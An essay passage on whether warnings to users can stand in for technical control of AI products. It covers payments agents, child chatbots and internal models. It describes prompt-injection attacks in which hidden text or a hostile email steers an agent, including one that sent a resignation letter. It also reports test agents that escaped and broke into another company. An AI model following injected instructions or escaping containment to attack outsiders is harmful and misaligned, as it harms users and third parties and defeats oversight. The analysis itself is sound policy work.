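However, a company may not know enough about the risks to inform users. A failure rate from last month's tests is of little use to customers if fraudsters have since found a trick that works every time. OpenAI did not expect the agents it was testing in July 2026 to break into another company, so it could not have warned that company.

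A provider can answer that it will also disclose what it doesn't know. People volunteer for drug trials knowing that some side effects are still unknown, and their consent still counts. But an ethics committee has to approve such a trial, and the doctors running it can stop it if volunteers fall ill. These controls exist partly because volunteers cannot judge an unknown risk for themselves. If a provider tells its customers that it doesn't know what its agent might do, that is therefore a reason for more outside control.

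### What the user can understand

Users don't need to know how a language model works to understand its risks. The judges in *Montgomery* said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform a patient of risks by bombarding the patient with technical information. Most adults can understand a warning such as "A stranger's email could make this agent send your money away."

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that legislators keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and attracts little opposition, although it rarely improves people's decisions. They distinguish overload, where a single notice contains more than people can absorb, from accumulation, where people receive more notices than they can attend to. A provider can fix overload by shortening its notice, but it cannot fix accumulation, because it does not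 control what other companies send. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited.

One reply is that most people don't need to read the terms, because everyone benefits if a few careful customers read them and leave bad providers. This requires enough careful customers, but Yannis Bakos and colleagues found in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. A better reply is that journalists and consumer groups can read the terms on everyone's behalf, though they tend to look at famous products.

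Ben-Shahar and Schneider also observe that people mostly want advice rather than data. The bank could therefore tell customers to connect the agent to an account that holds only enough money for one month's bills. A customer can follow that advice without understanding prompt injection, though it assumes that the bank lets her open a second account easily.

When the Japanese government drafted its guideline under the AI Act of 2025, it found limits to what the public could be expected to understand. In its outline, it asked people to understand the source, accuracy and generation process of AI output. One commenter objected that the generation process is often too hard to understand and that people cannot always trace the source. According to replies published by the Cabinet Office, the government deleted "generation process" from the duty and instead asked people to understand the characteristics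 of AI, including that this process tends to be a black box.

### Whether the user can act

A patient can refuse an operation, and a bank customer can keep paying her bills by hand instead of using an AI agent. When refusing is that easy, her use of the agent is good evidence that she accepts the risk. The evidence is weaker if the bank has closed her branch and charges for paper transfers, or if an employer requires staff to use the agent.

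A user who accepts the product may still be unable to act on the warning later. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the blame later fell on them.

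A payments agent could put its user in the same position. Suppose the provider warns her to check every payment, and the agent asks her to approve "electricity bill, €900". If a stranger controls the agent through hidden text, the stranger may also control that description. She approves the payment, and the bank has a record that she was warned and agreed.

The provider could reply that this is an argument for better information. If the bank's server showed the customer the payee's name directly from the payment order, the agent could not disguise it. That would help a good deal, especially if the bank also held the payment long enough for her to cancel it. But a trustworthy display and a delay are technical controls that the provider would have to build, so information would not be replacing control.

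### Who is harmed

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. By this principle, a mountaineer may risk her own life, and the account holder may risk her own €900. The principle does not cover her husband's half of the account, because he has not agreed to the risk.

If the premise allowed no risk to other people, no warning could be enough, because nearly every product puts others at some risk. A defender can relax the premise to require only that someone fully compensates other people for any harm. If the bank refunds the husband in full within a day, he has lost little, and the customer's choice carries more weight. This works for money, but not for an injury or for private letters that the agent has forwarded to a stranger.

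### What more control would cost

A safeguard can take up more of customers' time than the losses it prevents are worth. The agent in the earlier example performs 10 million tasks a month and makes 1,000 failures that cost €20 each. If the provider made customers approve every payment, and each approval took 30 seconds, they would spend about 83,000 hours a month to prevent at most €20,000 in losses, or 24 cents per hour of their time. Most customers would prefer to be warned about the risk and refunded when the agent fails.

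If each failure cost €900, the same hour would save at most €10.80, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. The provider could instead ask for approval only when the agent pays someone new. If that happened once in 100 tasks, customers would spend about 830 hours a month on approvals. If most thefts went to new payees, nearly every one of those hours would save hundreds of euros.

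The premise therefore depends on which safeguards someone has considered. A provider that compares a warning only with the clumsiest control will always find the warning preferable. It also has an incentive to count its own costs more thoroughly than its customers' losses. Asking the provider to publish the safeguards it rejected, with its reasons, would let others check its comparison.

A provider that calls control impossible may be right that nobody can guarantee a language model will never follow a hidden instruction. But the provider can still remove the agent's ability to make payments, or choose not to sell the agent. Those are technical controls, so the premise holds only if the product is worth having with the remaining risk.

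### The premises applied to four products

| Premise | Chatbot notice | Payments agent | Child's chatbot | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider can describe the risk | In general, but not answer by answer | How attacks work, but not how often they will succeed | Partly | Often only afterwards |
| User understands it | Usually | Often not | Doubtful | No user to inform |
| User can refuse or act | Yes, if checking is easy | Can refuse, but can rarely spot an attack | Doubtful | Outsiders cannot refuse |
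| Harm falls on the user | Depends on the task | Partly | Mostly | No |
| More control isn't worth it | Often | No | No | No |

A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes works best for tasks like writing a birthday speech, where it can replace further control. The user can tell whether the speech is good, a bad one hurts nobody, and a filter for bad jokes would be a waste of effort.

The same notice does much worse when a father asks how much medicine to give his daughter. He may well understand that the chatbot can be wrong, but he asked because he doesn't know the answer, and he can't tell from the notice whether this one is wrong. Any harm would fall on his daughter. The provider also has affordable alternatives, such as showing the dose from an official leaflet. A company cannot decide whether its notice is enough for the chatbot as a whole, because that depends on what people ask.

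### An agent sold with a warning

Companies already sell agents much like the one in the payments example. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting that lets agents click, type and work with a user's files in the background. The company warns that prompt injection through a document or on-screen content could make an agent leak data or install malware.

Microsoft first advised people to turn the setting on only "if you understand the security implications", as BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* reported. Microsoft now recommends that they read the information and understand those implications, but no longer makes understanding a condition of use. Users must also acknowledge a warning before the feature starts, according to It's FOSS, a site for open-source software users.

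Microsoft combines the warning with technical controls. The setting is off by default, and each agent works in a contained space under its own account, separate from the user's. Microsoft's principles also include keeping a tamper-evident log of what agents do and letting users review and approve an agent's plan. The company tightened the controls during the preview. At first, turning the setting on gave agents read and write access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures, and users could limit this only by turning the setting off. Since a build released in December 2025, users can choose for each agent whether to allow access always, never, or only after a prompt.

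Critics were not reassured. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* conceded only that there were mitigations "up to a point". In Ars Technica's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines and pilfer data* (2025), the security researcher Earlence Fernandes pointed out that users may not understand a permission prompt, or may come to click "yes" out of habit, and then the prompt no longer protects them. Another critic, Reed Mideke, said the industry did not know how to stop prompt injection and was shifting liability to the user.

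Mideke's charge is too strong for what Microsoft built, because the separate accounts and folder permissions limit the damage even if nobody reads the warning. The charge better fits the remaining risk, since an agent with permission to use the Documents folder can still leak its contents, and Microsoft lets the user decide whether to accept that risk.

The setting also fails the premise about who is harmed, because only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. On a family computer, one parent can read the warning and accept it for the other parent and the children. The later prompts reduce this problem if the person at the keyboard knows what they are for.

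When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, the company said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It described an attack from its own tests in which a hostile email in a user's inbox made the agent send the user's boss a letter of resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks, and it also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow instructions, and read its requests for confirmation carefully.

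Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote when Atlas came out that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times. OpenAI's advice is still better than a general notice, because users can follow it. Staying logged out limits what an attacker can reach even if the user stops paying attention. But it also makes the agent much less useful, since it can't do tasks that require an account, such as paying bills through the user's bank.

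A prompt-injection warning can't replace control of the payments agent. The provider can explain how an attack works, but the customer still can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white background. Other people also share her losses, and measures such as a list of approved payees are cheap to add. Once those measures are in place, the warning becomes useful for the narrower risk that remains, such as a false bill from a tradesman on the list.

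### A chatbot used by a child

The argument from respect for choice assumes that the person is able to choose. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords held that under English law a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. A doctor who relies on this has to talk to the child and judge her understanding, but no one makes that assessment when a 13-year-old opens a chatbot.

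Parents consent to medical treatment for younger children, and a chatbot provider could likewise inform parents and let them decide. This has some appeal, because parents know their children and differ on what suits a child. But while parents can ask a surgeon how an operation went, they usually don't see their child's conversations with a chatbot. Information given once, at sign-up, does little to help a child who grows dependent on the chatbot over months.

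OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, after the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. These tools give parents both control and information they can act on. But they protect only children whose parents set them up, and a teenager can avoid them by opening another account, so the most important protections have to work by default.

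Default protections for children also burden adults. A provider that must treat children differently needs to know who is a child, so adults may have to prove their age, and some will have harmless conversations blocked by mistake. These burdens are a fair objection to a badly designed control, but they don't show that warning the child would be enough.

### A model with no user to warn

The argument for informing users does not apply when a company runs a capable model only inside its own laboratory. The only users are staff, who already know about the risk, and the harm can fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face in the July intrusion. OpenAI could in theory have announced that it was testing models that attack software. Hugging Face might then have strengthened its defences, but it could not have refused to take part.

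In 2016, the secretariat of the Conference toward AI Network Society proposed leaving research in closed laboratories outside its guidelines, partly to protect academic freedom and partly because risks were relatively unlikely to spread from a space sealed off from outside networks. It asked developers to be ready to meet the principles by the time they connected a system or put it to use. The reasoning about risk is sound as long as the space is actually closed, but OpenAI's was not in July 2026.

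Disclosure can still help here if it goes to someone who can act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, should notify the AI Office or national regulators when they begin a large training run. They would also disclose the computing power they used and the results of capability evaluations. A regulator notified at that stage can ask questions before the model is finished. The institute also called for third-party assessment before such models reach the market, so it did not offer disclosure as a substitute for control.

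The final AI Act is narrower. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 covers internal models more directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the law gives that office no power to stop a run, and three months is much longer than the few days in which OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked. These reports can help legislators write better rules, but they would not have helped Hugging Face in July.

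### Information for people entitled to decide

The case for informing users is stronger when a decision about AI calls for a value judgement more than a safeguard. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) ask who should answer what they call hard normative questions under the AI Act, such as how much bias in a system is acceptable.

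Standards bodies could answer these questions, but their committees consist largely of technical experts and industry representatives, with no mandate from the public. They could instead look for an existing consensus and record it. Laux and colleagues use ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, to show how this can fail. A consumer policy committee within ISO wanted a standard that organisations could be certified against. A more diverse advisory group, including unions and environmental groups, recommended guidance only, and ISO published a text with no requirements. The EU's 52-member expert group on AI worked on its ethics guidelines for nine months and could not agree on uses to rule out.

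When a standard leaves such questions open, they fall to developers and providers, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out about the draft Act. Laux and colleagues therefore propose "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, but not ethical thresholds. Providers would have to give a standard set of results to the people with the legitimacy to decide, who would set the thresholds for their own situation.

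The credit-scoring software could either approve equal numbers of applicants in two districts or approve everyone who would repay. Under this proposal, the provider would have to report each district's approval rate and the share of reliable applicants refused there, for both settings. It could not report only the figure that made it look fair. The lender and the people it serves would choose between the two settings.

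Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections have less force here, because a lender has staff to read the results and every provider would report them in the same form. However, the "local" decision-maker may be the lender, which profits from one of the options, while the applicants have no say. Laux and colleagues want public participation as well as reporting, and their proposal depends on it. A small lender may also have no one who can interpret the results, and may accept the provider's default.

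The proposal would require providers to run tests and publish results that many now keep private, though it can be mistaken for a lighter form of regulation. It would replace the provider's discretion over values and leave the safeguards in place.

### Japan's plan to protect people who rely on information

Most companies use warnings to shift responsibility towards users. In 2016, the Conference's secretariat suggested a certification scheme that would have shifted it away from them. Developers could volunteer information about whether their AI met the guidelines' principles, and an independent body would check the information and certify the AI. If a certified AI then harmed a third party, the law would reduce or remove the liability of a user who had relied on the certificate, for example by treating the user as not negligent in relation to the harm.

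Suppose the account holder buys a certified agent, and a hostile email makes it forward malware to a neighbour, whose computer costs €1,000 to repair. The neighbour might ordinarily claim that the account holder was careless to use such an agent, but that claim would fail under the secretariat's plan. To avoid leaving the neighbour uncompensated, the secretariat suggested that the service provider or the developer should bear a suitable share of the liability, supported by insurance.

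Uncertified products would have stayed on the market, because the secretariat thought banning them would reduce competition. But anyone who chose one would have had no such protection, so buyers would have had a reason to prefer certified products and developers a reason to seek certificates. One member of the Conference, Ohya, warned that the market might neglect minorities and human rights. The secretariat agreed and proposed that governments consider legislation to protect interests that nobody should trade away.

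It also suggested helping injured people whether or not the AI was certified. The provider and developer would normally have to prove their side of the case, since they know far more about the system than the person it harmed. Insurers might charge less for systems that met the principles.

This is a better use of information than a disclaimer, because a developer would lose money if its statement turned out to be wrong. But a user free of liability has less reason to be careful, although the suggested rule would excuse her only for the risk itself, and perhaps not for ignoring an obvious alarm. It would also have been hard to certify compliance with principles as loose as the Conference's. After businesses objected, the ministry dropped both certification and the relief for users that depended on it.

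### Government action or users' judgement first

Nine years later, between 21 and 27 November 2025, the Japanese government received 352 comments on the outline of its guideline, 44 of them about the section on what the public should do. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, some commenters argued that before leaving matters to people's own initiative, the government should establish the risks accurately, tell people about them, and act itself, including through legislation.

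One commenter wrote that teaching AI literacy will never stop people who use AI to spread slander or false information. Another described a fake image of a bear in a town, at a time when bear attacks were a serious problem in Japan. Town officials believed the image and issued a warning from the town's official account. The commenter feared that officials who had learned to suspect such images would hesitate when a real bear appeared, and that people might die. According to a further comment, even well-informed people would have to spend more time checking. In the bear example, the residents were affected by someone else's choice to use AI.

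A comment written from the point of view of businesses argued instead that the government urgently needed to teach people to judge AI output for themselves, because people were already being harmed by trusting AI too much. It added that companies would continue to work on the risks.

The two positions are partly compatible, because legislators can pass a law during the years it takes to teach people. They differ on what should happen during those years. The government kept the guideline voluntary and kept the section on the public's role. Several commenters had asked for compulsory labelling. The government did not require it, but added a passage on technology that lets people tell when AI has produced an image or text.
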